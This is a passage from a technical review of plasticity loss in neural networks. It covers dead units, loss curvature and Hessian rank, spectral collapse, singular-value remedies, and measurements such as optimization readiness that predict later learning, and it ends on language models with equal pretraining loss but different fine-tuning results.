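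In the ImageNet experiment, the network with controlled firing rates also used weight decay and batch normalization, which adjusts each unit's sums to a standard average and spread across a batch. These two techniques alone reached 88.8 percent, the same as continual backpropagation. Firing-rate control added one percentage point, a small but consistent gain across all ten task sequences.

The team also tested firing-rate control with LayerNorm on Rainbow in six Atari games. They compared it with ordinary Rainbow, Rainbow with LayerNorm, and Rainbow with both LayerNorm and continual backpropagation. Firing-rate control scored highest in four games and tied for highest in the other two.

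The choice of 50 percent comes from information theory. A unit that is active on half the inputs gives one bit of information about which input it received, while one that is active on 5 percent gives about 0.29 bits. But the best network on the ImageNet tasks, with 91.2 percent accuracy, had firing rates spread over the whole range. It used weight decay and a version of LayerNorm without learned scale and shift. Pushing its units' firing rates toward 50 percent lowered its accuracy by half a percentage point. Keeping units away from the extremes may matter more than the exact rate.

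### Losing plasticity without dead units

Dead units cannot fully explain plasticity loss. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* reports that networks often lose plasticity while their units still respond, and that the number of dead units did not correlate consistently with plasticity across tasks. Dohare and colleagues also found plasticity loss with five activation functions other than ReLU, including leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative sums and so never blocks the gradient completely.

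In Dohare and colleagues' experiments on MNIST with scrambled pixels, up to 25 percent of the units had died after 800 tasks. The weights had also grown, and the effective rank of the activations had fallen. The team regards each change as a partial explanation for the loss of plasticity.

The activation-function study found a second kind of failure. Accuracy was best when the slope for negative sums was between about 0.6 and 0.9. It dropped as the slope approached 1, even though very few units were dead. The study links this drop to unstable training and sharp increases in curvature.

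### Dead units as spare capacity

A network may also have more units than it needs, and could lose some without harm. When Sokar and colleagues permanently removed dormant units, the agents' performance did not suffer. Those units were doing nothing useful at the time. The test doesn't show whether they could have become useful, but the gains from ReDo suggest that some could.

In an earlier study, Norton's five Pong agents with fixed random early layers reached expert scores with only 3 to 8 of 64 units live. But they learned slowly, taking at least 8.9 times as many steps as an agent with trained early layers to reach an average score of zero.

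Keeping more units alive does not always help either. In Breakout, Norton cut the learning rate of the first trained layer to 1/49 of its usual value, and the median number of live units rose from 14.5 to 43, but the scores fell. The lower learning rate may have slowed learning, so this doesn't show the extra units were useless. In a set of image classifiers, raising the offset reduced the median number of live units from 58 to 19 out of 64, while median accuracy rose from 92.8 to 96.4 percent.

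Dead units can also come back, although Sokar and colleagues found that dormant units in DQN mostly stayed dormant. When Norton let the early layers of the Pong agents learn, the number of live units first fell to 16–23 of 64 and later rose to 63 or 64. A dead unit's own weights receive no gradient, but the layers before it can still learn through the active units, which changes the dead unit's inputs. The offset fell over the same period, but Norton did not test whether this revived the units. A count of dead units at one checkpoint may therefore overstate how much of the network has permanently stopped learning, especially early in training.

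## Curvature of the loss on new tasks

A network can learn slowly even when all its units respond and receive gradients. This happens if the loss on the new task is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. The steep directions limit the learning rate, so the network makes slow progress along the flat ones.

### The Hessian and the learning rate

The Hessian matrix $H$ gives the rates at which the slopes in the gradient change. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope for parameter $i$ changes as parameter $j$ moves. For a small move $\delta$ from parameters with gradient $g$,

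$$L(\theta+\delta) \approx L(\theta) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

The eigenvectors of $H$ are directions at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ of each is the curvature of the loss along it. If the loss is shaped like a bowl, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error along an eigenvector by $1-\eta\lambda$. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate:

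$$\eta < \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

Suppose a loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, which limits the learning rate to 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step removes all the error in the steep direction, but each step multiplies the error in the flat direction by 0.9999, so that error takes about 6,900 steps to halve. Even at the limit, it would take about 3,500. At a learning rate of 0.03, the error in the steep direction doubles in size at every step.

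### A good fit to the old task

How fast a network learns a new task depends partly on how strongly its outputs respond to each parameter, and low loss on the old task doesn't show this.

For example, take a network that multiplies two fixed features by trainable weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adds the results. The features depend on two unrelated inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The old task was to output $x_1$, and the new task is to output $x_2$. With half the squared error as the loss, the curvature for each weight is the average square of its feature. Two networks that solve the old task perfectly can then differ as follows:

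| Features | Weights | Output | Curvatures | Steps to halve the error in $w_2$ at a learning rate of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10x_1$ and $0.1x_2$ | 0.1 and 0 | $x_1$ | 100 and 0.01 | 6,900 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 and 0 | $x_1$ | 1 and 1 | 69 |

The first network had the same flat direction during the old task, but it did no harm because the old task didn't need $x_2$.

This kind of slow progress appears in practice. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* paused the training of reinforcement-learning agents at intervals and trained copies of their networks on random new targets for 2,000 steps. In the paper's learning curves, the loss fell more slowly and erratically for copies from later checkpoints, but it did not get stuck early at a high value.

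### Training compared with random steps

Random starting weights are chosen to make training easy, so any movement away from them might make a network harder to train. The same paper tested this by starting two networks from identical weights. One learned to earn rewards by naming handwritten digits. At each step, the other network's weights moved the same distance as the first network's, but in a random direction.

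The experimenters then measured both networks' Hessians on a new task, which was to output their current answers plus random noise. The largest eigenvalues grew in both networks, but much faster in the trained one.

The trained network also developed interference, where a step that reduces the loss on one example raises it on another. The paper's measure of this is the cosine of the angle between the two examples' gradients. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of −0.8, so a small step down the first gradient raises the loss on the second example. Negative cosines appeared in the trained network but not in the randomly moved one.

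The direction of the training steps therefore matters as well as their size. But the experiment used one small task and did not test whether the extra curvature slowed later learning. In the paper's Atari experiments, the Hessian's eigenvalues had no obvious relationship to the agents' scores. Gradient similarity across examples matched the scores better. In Freeway, gradients stayed nearly parallel in every run that failed to learn, though this could be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause.

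### Losing directions of curvature

Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, focus on how many directions are curved instead of how sharply the most curved one bends. They propose that networks lose plasticity when the Hessian at the start of a new task has a low effective rank, defined as the smallest number of eigenvalues whose absolute values add up to at least 99 percent of the total. For example, a Hessian with eigenvalues 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 2, while one with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01 has an effective rank of 1.

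They first looked for counterexamples to earlier explanations. They trained networks with four activation functions on 1,280 handwritten digits and reshuffled the labels after every 200 passes through the data. Networks with ReLU and leaky ReLU units lost plasticity. Those with tanh units, which squash their sums into the range from −1 to 1, did not, and neither did those with no nonlinearity at all. Each earlier explanation failed for at least one of the four:

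| Proposed cause of plasticity loss | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Updates get smaller | Leaky ReLU lost plasticity while its updates grew |
| Units go dormant | Leaky ReLU lost plasticity without a rise in dormancy |
| The activations' effective rank falls | It fell early on with tanh, but the error stayed constant |
| Weights grow | They kept growing in the linear network, which kept its plasticity |

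In another test, with leaky ReLU, a penalty that kept the activations' rank high did not prevent plasticity loss. When the team trained the tanh network on more tasks, it eventually lost plasticity too, and its Hessian rank fell while the rank of its activations did not.

The team then used four larger benchmarks: handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, handwritten digits with random labels, CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, and two-class ImageNet tasks. Hessian rank tended to fall when networks lost plasticity. This is a correlation, and the team says it doesn't know what makes networks lose curvature.

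Their remedy, the Wasserstein regularizer, keeps the distribution of each layer's weights close to its starting distribution. It sorts the current and starting weights separately and penalizes the squared differences between the two sorted lists. For example, if three weights start at −1, 0 and 2 and end at 2, −1 and 0, the penalty is zero. Penalizing each weight's squared distance from its own starting value would instead give 14. The regularizer preserved Hessian rank and plasticity, and gave the lowest error of the methods compared on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tasks.

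A single change can both raise the largest eigenvalue and lower the effective rank. If 100 directions each have a curvature of 1, the effective rank is 100. If the curvature of one direction rises to 10,000, the effective rank drops to 1, although the other 99 are as curved as before. Learning slows along those 99 because the maximum stable learning rate has fallen from 2 to 0.0002.

### Spectral collapse

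Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, take into account how long a network has to learn each task. If training lasts $K$ steps, the error along a direction shrinks to a fraction $\gamma$ or less only if

$$\lambda \ge \frac{1-\gamma^{1/K}}{\eta} \approx \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\eta K}$$

With 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, training can reduce the error along a direction to a tenth of its initial value only if the curvature in that direction is at least 0.23. For a simplified network whose outputs are linear in its trainable weights, the team proved that training can succeed only if little of the initial error lies in directions with curvature below the threshold. They call the disappearance of directions above the threshold spectral collapse.

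On the two-class ImageNet tasks, the Hessian of an ordinarily trained network's loss had a broad range of positive eigenvalues at the start of task 50. By the start of task 300, most had shrunk toward zero, leaving a few isolated large ones. Networks that started a task with a larger share of eigenvalues above 0.03 tended to reach higher test accuracy on it.

To prevent the collapse, the team combined a penalty on large weights with a reward for a high effective rank in the activations. They compared this method, L2-ER, with six others on four benchmarks: 800 tasks of digits with scrambled pixels, the ImageNet tasks, CIFAR-100 with a growing number of classes, and the four-legged robot on a floor with changing friction. They used ten random seeds for ImageNet and five for each of the other benchmarks.

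| Training method | Where it lost plasticity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | All four benchmarks |
| Activation-rank reward alone | All four benchmarks |
| Weight penalty alone | ImageNet tasks |
| Continual backpropagation | CIFAR-100 |
| LayerNorm with weight penalty | Scrambled digits |
| Limit on each layer's largest singular value | CIFAR-100 |
| L2-ER | None |

The failure of continual backpropagation on CIFAR-100 conflicts with the result of Dohare and colleagues, so these rankings probably depend on the settings.

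Methods that kept plasticity also kept a broad range of eigenvalues, but they changed the weights and activations too, so the comparison doesn't isolate curvature. The team describes its causal claim as empirical. Part of the theoretical case for the weight penalty is also weak, because although the penalty adds a constant to every eigenvalue of the total loss, this extra curvature pulls the weights toward zero, not toward a solution of the new task.

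A classifier can learn quickly even where the curvature of its loss is low. Suppose a network gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.001. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is then only about 0.001, but the slope is −0.999, close to the steepest possible, so the network can correct its answer quickly.

### Adding gradient noise

High Hessian rank does not guarantee plasticity either. Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025), in *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, compared two networks whose Hessian ranks stayed similarly high. The one trained with weight decay fell to about 10 percent accuracy, while the one with the Wasserstein regularizer stayed at around 65 percent. (In tests by Wang and colleagues, a measure based on gradients also ranked checkpoints more reliably than Hessian rank did.)

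Baveja and colleagues argue that the safe step size also depends on the noise from training on small batches. If $g$ is the true gradient, $B$ is the batch size, $\sigma^2$ is the variance between examples and $L$ is the greatest curvature along the step, then a step of size $\alpha$ reduces the loss on average if

$$\alpha < \frac{2}{L}\cdot\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2+\sigma^2/B}$$

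With a curvature of 100 and no noise, the limit is 0.02, as before. If $\lVert g\rVert^2 = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 900$ and the batch has 100 examples, the limit falls to 0.002. With a batch of 900, it would be 0.01.

The second part of their account is volatility, or how much the measured curvature varies from step to step. A learning rate that is safe at the average curvature can be too high when the curvature spikes. In a network trained with weight decay, volatility rose before accuracy collapsed.

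One method combines noise and volatility into a limit for each layer and lowers a layer's learning rate whenever its steps exceed the limit. The test used a small network trained with Adam on 40 tasks of classifying digits with random labels. With weight decay alone, accuracy eventually fell to chance, but with the adjusted learning rates it kept improving. The method also helped networks with the Wasserstein regularizer and networks with CReLU, an activation function that gives every unit a path for gradients.

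Steps became too large as the weights grew in these networks, whereas weight growth made steps too small in the networks with normalization described earlier, where raising the learning rate helped. A network that has lost plasticity may therefore need larger or smaller steps, depending on its architecture and optimizer.

### Evening out the weights

Two methods from 2026 act on the weight matrices instead of the Hessian. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. If one is 10 and another is 0.1, the matrix stretches one direction 100 times as much as the other. A gradient passing back through the matrix is stretched just as unevenly, so earlier layers receive little signal about errors in the weak direction.

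*SingularClip* reports that this unevenness grew roughly exponentially in every layer except the last when a network trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. To test whether unevenness slows learning, the experimenters built untrained networks in which only some singular values were large, keeping the total weight norm constant. Networks with fewer large singular values took more steps to fit a set of handwritten digits. This is good evidence of a causal effect, because neither earlier training nor weight size can explain the difference.

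The slowdown may be milder than the example with curvatures of 100 and 0.01 suggests. For a two-layer linear network with a fixed weight norm, the paper proves a lower bound on learning time that grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values. Raising that ratio from 100 to 10,000 only about doubles the bound. The earlier calculation kept the curvature fixed, but a weak direction gets stronger as the network learns to use it.

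The proposed remedy periodically clips every singular value to between $1/c$ and $c$. With $c=2$, values of 10, 1 and 0.1 become 2, 1 and 0.5. On five series of image tasks, clipping gave higher training accuracy than six other methods, including normalize-and-project, shrink-and-perturb and a limit on only the largest singular value. In simulated robot control, clipping helped when agents made four or eight updates per step of experience, but the ordinary agent did better overall with one update per step.

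Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, go further and set all the singular values to about 1 before new data arrive. For a weight matrix $W$, the closest matrix with this property is

$$\widetilde W = W(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$$

The team proved that, with such weights, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue stays below a bound if the inputs are standardized, the derivatives are bounded and the pattern of active ReLU units is fixed. The bound gives no information about flat directions.

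In tests on image classifiers trained first on 10 percent of the data and then on all of it, FIRE gave the best results on CIFAR-10 and on a small version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, where the network was a transformer, a method called DASH, which shrinks weights by amounts that depend on the data, did better.

The largest Hessian eigenvalue on the upcoming data, measured right after the reset, was lower with FIRE than with shrink-and-perturb, and especially low with DASH, which changed the weights most. The method that flattens the loss most is therefore not always the best, possibly because it also erases more of what the network has learned.

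### What a curvature measurement depends on

Curvature depends on both the network and the task, so the choice of task can change the result. Prakash and colleagues found no clear relationship between Hessian rank and performance across all 20 stages of CIFAR-100. By the last stage, the network had already trained on 95 of the 100 classes used to measure its curvature, so a low rank partly reflected what it had learned. The relationship was clearer in the first ten stages.

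The scale of the weights matters too. For the toy network with output $abx$ and a new example in which the input 1 should give $y$, the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 2ab-y\\ 2ab-y & a^2\end{pmatrix}$$

With $y=2$, weights of 10 and 0.1 give curvatures of 100 and 0.01, while weights of 1 and 1 give curvatures of 1 and 1. Because of this difference, plain gradient descent trains the two networks at different speeds. But Path-SGD, which adjusts for such rescaling, trained rescaled copies of a network identically, so a difference in their Hessians would have wrongly suggested that they learn differently. For networks trained with Adam, Baveja and colleagues therefore measure curvature after accounting for Adam's scaling of each parameter.

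Large networks also require approximations, because the Hessian of a network with 400,000 parameters has 160 billion entries. Lewandowski and colleagues estimate its rank from the gradients of individual examples, so the estimate can't exceed the number of examples. They compared this estimate with the exact Hessian's rank in a small network and found it accurate for the first few tasks but less accurate later. Prakash and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors.

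The two teams also count directions differently. If every eigenvalue shrank to a thousandth of its size, the rank under the 99 percent rule would stay the same, while the number of eigenvalues above 0.03 could drop to zero.

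## Tests of which measurements predict later learning

Weight size, dormant units and curvature all correlate with plasticity loss in some experiments but not in others. To find out which predicts later learning, researchers compute several measurements on the same saved networks, then train copies of those networks on a new task to see how much they learn.

### What the measurements should predict

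The result depends on what counts as learning. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* uses a random-target probe, which tests whether a network can still change its predictions in arbitrary ways. The experimenters copy the network's parameters $\theta_t$ and train the copy for 2,000 steps to match a random function of the inputs. If $\ell(\theta_t^*)$ is the copy's final loss, the network's plasticity is

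$$\mathcal{P}(\theta_t) = b - \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta_t^*)]$$

The average covers ten random functions, and $b$ is the loss from always guessing the average target. To create the targets, the experimenters pass each input $x$ through a second network $f$ with random weights $\omega_0$ and compute

$$g(x) = a + \sin\!\big(10^5 f(x;\omega_0)\big)$$

A difference of 0.0001 in the second network's output moves the sine through more than a full cycle, so even similar inputs get unrelated targets. The constant $a$ is the trained network's average output. Without it, a fresh network would have an unfair advantage because its outputs already average close to zero.

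Wang and colleagues instead use the $k$-step gain $G^{(k)}$ defined earlier, the share of the loss on a new task that $k$ steps of training remove. The two measures can rank networks differently. Suppose one network's loss falls from 1.0 to 0.2 and another's falls from 0.2 to 0.1 in the same number of steps. With $b = 1$, the second network has the higher plasticity (0.9 compared with 0.8), but the first has the higher gain (0.8 compared with 0.5).

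### Correlations that change sign

*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* applied its probe to 128 DQN agents. Each agent saw pictures from the ten classes of either MNIST or CIFAR-10. In the simplest version of the task, it earned a reward for choosing the action that matched the picture's class. Other versions used random labels or rewarded only one class.

The experimenters reasoned that a quantity that causes plasticity loss should correlate with it in the same direction in every setting. None of the four quantities they tested did:

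| Measurement | What reversed its correlation with plasticity |
|---|---|
| Weight norm | The image collection |
| Rank of the weight matrices | The image collection |
| Rank of the features | The reward rule |
| Share of inactive units | The reward rule |

Larger weights correlated with more plasticity loss on CIFAR-10 but with slightly less on MNIST. No setting showed more than a weak correlation, and many showed none.

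If a measurement's correlation with later learning reverses from one network to another, that is stronger evidence against using it as a predictor than against it being a cause. Large weights can slow learning in a network with normalization layers and make training unstable in one without them. Their effect may therefore depend on the network, and someone who measures only the weight norm can't tell which effect to expect.

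Baveja and colleagues looked for more counterexamples by comparing pairs of networks. In each pair, a measurement that should warn of lost trainability gave the wrong answer:

| Measurement | Network that lost trainability | Network that kept it better |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Rose (leaky ReLU, slope 0.7) | Rose similarly (leaky ReLU, slope 0.3) |
| Largest curvature | Rose (leaky ReLU, slope 0.7) | Rose (leaky ReLU, slope 0.3) |
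| Gradient norm | Fell (batch normalization with weight decay) | Fell faster (Wasserstein regularizer) |
| Gradient relative to weights | Fell (leaky ReLU) | Fell (no nonlinearity) |
| Balance between positive and negative sums in each unit | Stable (batch normalization with weight decay) | Fell (leaky ReLU, slope 0.3) |

The paper's own limit on the step size, which combines gradient noise with the volatility of the curvature, predicted drops in accuracy more consistently than either measurement alone.

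Language models show similar mismatches. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tracked average weight size, dormant units and two kinds of poorly functioning attention head in models with 5 to 83 million parameters. None of these measurements exactly matched the decline in learning. In one experiment, average weight size kept growing while the models were still getting better at learning the test tasks.

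Many properties of a network drift steadily over a long series of tasks. If the weights grow with every task while accuracy falls, the two will correlate even if neither affects the other. *Local Redundancy* (2026) therefore adjusts for the number of tasks completed before comparing predictors. It proposes a measure based on how a network memorizes synthetic data. Over thousands of image-classification tasks, this measure correlated with accuracy on future tasks more strongly than effective rank, the share of dormant units or weight norm did.

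### Comparing training methods

Robine and colleagues compared networks trained with different plasticity remedies. On CIFAR-100, where all eight methods used the same architecture and weight decay, networks with more dormant units tended to have smaller weights (rank correlation −0.95). The team attributes this to weight decay, which shrinks a dormant unit's weights unopposed because the unit receives no gradient from the loss. Small weights can therefore be a symptom of plasticity loss, although researchers more often associate it with large ones.

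On the two-class ImageNet tasks, weight size differed mainly between methods with and without batch normalization. The average ended below 0.13 in the three without it and above 0.54 in the six with it.

Effective rank was useful on only one of the two benchmarks. On the ImageNet tasks, it ended at 92 with ordinary training and between 257 and 333 with the methods that combined batch normalization and weight decay. On CIFAR-100, the methods' curves kept crossing, and most of the final differences were smaller than the standard error.

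The spectral norm, the largest factor by which any layer stretches its input, showed the opposite pattern. It closely followed dormancy on CIFAR-100, but on the ImageNet tasks, the network with ordinary training had the most dormant units and only the fifth-largest spectral norm.

The team argues that firing rates were informative on both benchmarks. They base this on a comparison of firing-rate distributions with accuracy, not on a numerical score of predictive power. The comparison is also between training methods, and a measurement that separates good methods from bad ones may not show which of two checkpoints from the same run will learn faster.

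### A network with high-rank features that cannot learn

Wang and colleagues proved that a network can have features of nearly full rank and still make no progress on a new task. They define effective rank using a matrix's singular values. If $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value divided by the sum of them all, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

A matrix with 98 equal singular values and no others has an effective rank of 98.

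Their construction works for four or more inputs. With 100 inputs, each input is a list of 100 numbers, with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and all its output weights start at zero. Hidden units 1 to 98 each output 0.5 for the input with the same number and 0 for every other input. No unit responds to inputs 99 and 100. The features have an effective rank of 98, close to the maximum of 100.

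The new task is to output 1 for input 99, −1 for input 100 and 0 for the rest. The network currently outputs 0 for every input, so it is wrong only on the last two. The gradient for an output weight is the average, over all inputs, of the error times the hidden unit's activation. The error is zero on the first 98 inputs and the activation is zero on the last two, so every output weight has zero gradient. The hidden weights have zero gradients too, because the output weights are zero. Gradient descent therefore never changes the network, whatever the learning rate.

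A network with random hidden weights does much better. Each of its units responds to about half the inputs, so about half the units respond to exactly one of inputs 99 and 100 and can help tell them apart. The team proved that if such a network is wide enough, one step at a suitable learning rate very probably removes almost all the loss. With $M$ hidden units, the average share of the loss that remains is $199/M$, so 2,000 units remove about 90 percent on average.

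When the random network is very wide, its features have an effective rank of only about 88. The network that can't learn the task therefore has a higher effective rank than the one that learns most of it in a single step.

The first network can learn other tasks. If the targets are 1 for input 1, −1 for input 2 and 0 for the rest, the network fits them exactly after one step at a learning rate of 400. Its features and their rank are the same for both tasks, so a measurement that ignores the labels cannot predict which task the network can learn.

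The paper gives a similar construction for classification. In both constructions, the rank of the empirical neural tangent kernel, a table showing how similar the gradients of the network's output are for each pair of inputs, also fails to predict learning. The examples, which the team describes as deliberately artificial, show that high rank doesn't guarantee learning, but not how often networks with high rank fail to learn in ordinary training.

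### Optimization readiness

Wang and colleagues propose a measurement that uses the new task's labels. Optimization readiness is the product of gradient strength $S$ and gradient reliability $R$:

$$S = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{L}, \qquad R = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2+V}, \qquad \text{readiness} = S\,R$$

Here $g$ is the gradient over the whole task, $L$ is the loss, and $V$ is the average squared difference between the gradient on a small batch and $g$. For example, if $\lVert g\rVert^2 = 1$, $L = 0.5$ and $V = 3$, the strength is 2, the reliability is 0.25 and the readiness is 0.5. In the construction above, the network that can't learn has a readiness of zero.

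The team proved that readiness guarantees some progress in one step of stochastic gradient descent. The proof assumes that batch gradients average out to the true gradient, and that a number $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient can change as the parameters move. If $\hat g$ is the gradient on one batch, the loss after a step is at most

$$L - \eta\, g\cdot\hat g + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\eta^2\lVert\hat g\rVert^2$$

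Averaged over batches, $g\cdot\hat g$ becomes $\lVert g\rVert^2$ and $\lVert\hat g\rVert^2$ becomes $\lVert g\rVert^2/R$. Dividing by $L$, and replacing the factor of one half with 1 for a simpler but weaker bound, gives

$$G^{(1)} \ge \eta S\left(1-\frac{\eta\beta}{R}\right)$$

The right-hand side is positive when the learning rate is below $R/\beta$. It is largest at half that rate, where it equals the readiness divided by $4\beta$.

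The bound guarantees a minimum gain but not a correct ranking. At a fixed, very small learning rate, it is close to $\eta S$, so reliability hardly matters. At higher rates, the result depends on curvature, which readiness leaves out.

If the toy network with output $abx$ has to learn that the input 1 should give 2, its readiness is 4 with weights of 1 and 1, and about 200 with weights of 10 and 0.1. (There is only one example, so the reliability is 1.) The second network learns much faster at a learning rate of 0.01, but at 0.1 it diverges while the first still learns. The curvature near the second network's weights is about 100, so the guarantee doesn't cover the higher rate. Strictly, no single $\beta$ covers all possible weights even in this network, because the curvature keeps growing with the weights.

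### Ranking saved networks

Wang and colleagues tested readiness on two standard benchmarks for plasticity loss. In slowly changing regression, each input is a list of zeros and ones, and one of the slowly changing entries flips every 1,000 examples. A fixed random network supplies the targets. In permuted MNIST, each task shuffles the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way. The regression networks had two hidden layers of 5 units, and the digit classifiers had three layers of 100.

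The team trained 20 networks on each benchmark, for 1,000 tasks on one and 800 on the other, and saved a checkpoint every five tasks. They then measured each checkpoint's gain on tasks it hadn't trained on, averaging over 128 short training runs. A measurement's ranking accuracy is the share of checkpoint pairs that it puts in the same order as their gains, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Measurement | Regression, 1 step | Regression, 100 steps | Permuted MNIST, 1 step | Permuted MNIST, 100 steps |
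|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 0.987 | 0.977 | 0.906 | 0.899 |
| Effective rank of features | 0.698 | 0.704 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| 99 percent rank of features | 0.689 | 0.694 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| 99 percent rank of tangent kernel | 0.765 | 0.779 | – | – |
| 99 percent rank of Hessian | 0.734 | 0.746 | 0.821 | 0.717 |
| Share of active units | 0.671 | 0.679 | 0.346 | 0.391 |

A 99 percent rank is the smallest number of singular values whose squares make up 99 percent of the total.

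Readiness was the best predictor in every column, but its lead was much smaller on permuted MNIST. There, the share of active units predicted worse than chance, because checkpoints with more active units usually learned less.

Part of readiness's large lead on regression may come from the scoring. If a measurement gives two checkpoints the same value, the pair counts as an error unless their gains are also equal. The regression networks have only ten hidden units, so the share of active units can take only 11 values, and the 99 percent rank of their features is at most 5. Ties must be common for these measurements and rare for readiness, which varies continuously. Ties don't explain the low score of effective rank, which also varies continuously.

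The comparison also leaves out some simple measurements, including weight norm, gradient norm and the number of tasks completed. Task count might predict well, because the gains rose early in training and then gradually declined. The most trainable checkpoints were therefore not the earliest ones. The team suggests that the early rise may come from earlier tasks helping with later ones.

### Measuring readiness or trying the task

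Estimating readiness requires labeled examples from the new task. Anyone with those examples can also train a copy of the network for a few steps and measure how much it learns. In the main experiments, estimating readiness took a gradient over 10,000 examples and 128 more gradients on batches of four. A trial run of 100 steps at the same batch size takes gradients on only 400 examples, though measuring the loss on all 10,000 before and after requires more computation. A single trial is noisier than an average over 128 batches, but it measures the gain directly.

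Using less data can greatly reduce the computation needed to estimate readiness. On regression, readiness remained the best predictor with only ten labeled examples. On permuted MNIST, cutting the data to 1,000 or 100 examples made it less accurate, and sometimes worse than rank measurements that used the full dataset. It was still the best predictor when every measurement used the same amount of data.

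The team tested predictions only up to 100 steps ahead. The digit classifiers trained for 10,000 updates on each task, so 100 steps cover only the beginning of learning. The trial runs also used plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, while the original training used Adam at higher rates. All the networks were small, and the team lists larger networks and reinforcement learning as future work.

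Gain also measures only how much the loss falls on the task, not how well the network generalizes. The warm-started networks described earlier could still fit their training data but did worse on new examples, so high readiness would not have ruled out that problem.

### Whether training history helps

A record of a network's training might contain information that measurements of its current state miss. Hofmann and Mäder tested this in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026), using small networks with three kinds of history. Some repeated the same three tasks, some got a new task each time, and some alternated between conflicting tasks. All then trained on a common task. At four points during that task, they trained a copy of each network on a new task for 100 updates and recorded how much its loss fell on average.

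To check that this probe could detect differences that don't show in the outputs, they first rescaled a quarter of the units in each hidden layer without changing the network's function. Halving or doubling the incoming weights had too small an effect to pass their test. Reducing them to an eighth had a clear effect, which grew steadily with the strength of the rescaling.

One model then predicted the probe results from 748 features of the current network, including weight norms, gradient norms and the result of one trial update. Adding a short summary of the training history increased the prediction error by 21 percent. The 90 percent interval ran from an 8 percent decrease to a 92 percent increase, so a small benefit from the history remains possible.

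This is weak evidence that history adds nothing, because the test used only six networks. Hofmann and Mäder estimate that they would have needed at least 195 to reliably detect a 10 percent improvement. The model without history also predicted poorly. Its typical error was 1.33 times the standard deviation of the responses used to fit it, about twice its error on the networks used for model selection.

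In a second experiment, a run's history did help with longer-range forecasts. Hofmann and Mäder predicted the final test error of 1,560 training runs that lasted up to 240 passes through the data. After 12 passes, a forecast based on the run so far had a 30 percent smaller error than one that assumed the current validation error would stay the same. After 48 passes, the two forecasts showed no clear difference in error. They suggest that history is useful only while the outcome is hard to predict from the current state, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

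### Networks that have memorized their data

Optimization readiness would be a poor predictor of whether a memorizing network will later generalize. In the earlier model with two weights, the training example fixes $w_1$ at 1, and the test output is $w_2$, which should be 0. The memorizing solution (1, 5) and the generalizing solution (1, 0) both have zero training loss, so both have zero gain and zero readiness by definition. Weight decay will slowly correct the memorizing solution's test output, but readiness doesn't account for weight decay.

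Computing readiness on the test example instead doesn't solve this. The test loss is $\tfrac12 w_2^2$ and its slope is $w_2$, so the gradient strength is 2 whenever $w_2$ isn't zero, both at $w_2 = 5$, when the model has barely begun to improve, and at $w_2 = 0.05$, when it is almost correct. The model never trains on the test example, and this value only describes how fast it would learn if it did.

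With cross-entropy, the training loss never quite reaches zero, so readiness is still positive. But it then measures how quickly the network can reduce the small remaining loss. A fall from 0.001 to 0.0005 is a gain of 0.5, whether it comes from learning the rule or from becoming more confident in memorized answers.

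## Language models with similar pretraining loss and different results after fine-tuning

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers track its progress with the validation loss, the average cross-entropy on text held out from training. At a loss of 2.6, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 7 percent (geometric mean). In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller dataset, such as instructions paired with good responses.

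The pretrained model with the lowest validation loss is not always the best after fine-tuning, so choosing a model by that loss can be a mistake. In some experiments, models with equal loss gave different results on later tasks, so they differed in some important way that the loss didn't measure. In others, the model with the lower loss ended up worse. A fine-tuned model can do badly because it learned too little of the new task or because it forgot too much of what it knew, and a single score often doesn't show which.

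### Equal loss on artificial text

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared models whose losses were all close to the lowest possible value. That value is unknown for real text, so they used three artificial sources that give the exact probability of every token: a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (a process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol from each), and the language model OPT, restricted to a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They trained the models to fill in missing tokens rather than predict the next one.

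The team found three ways to change later results while the pretraining loss stayed almost the same. Continuing to train after the loss had leveled off improved them, and so did using a larger model. Adding a training objective designed to spoil later tasks made them worse. The table shows results on the grammar, where the later tasks were to identify hidden parts of a sentence's structure:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
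|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

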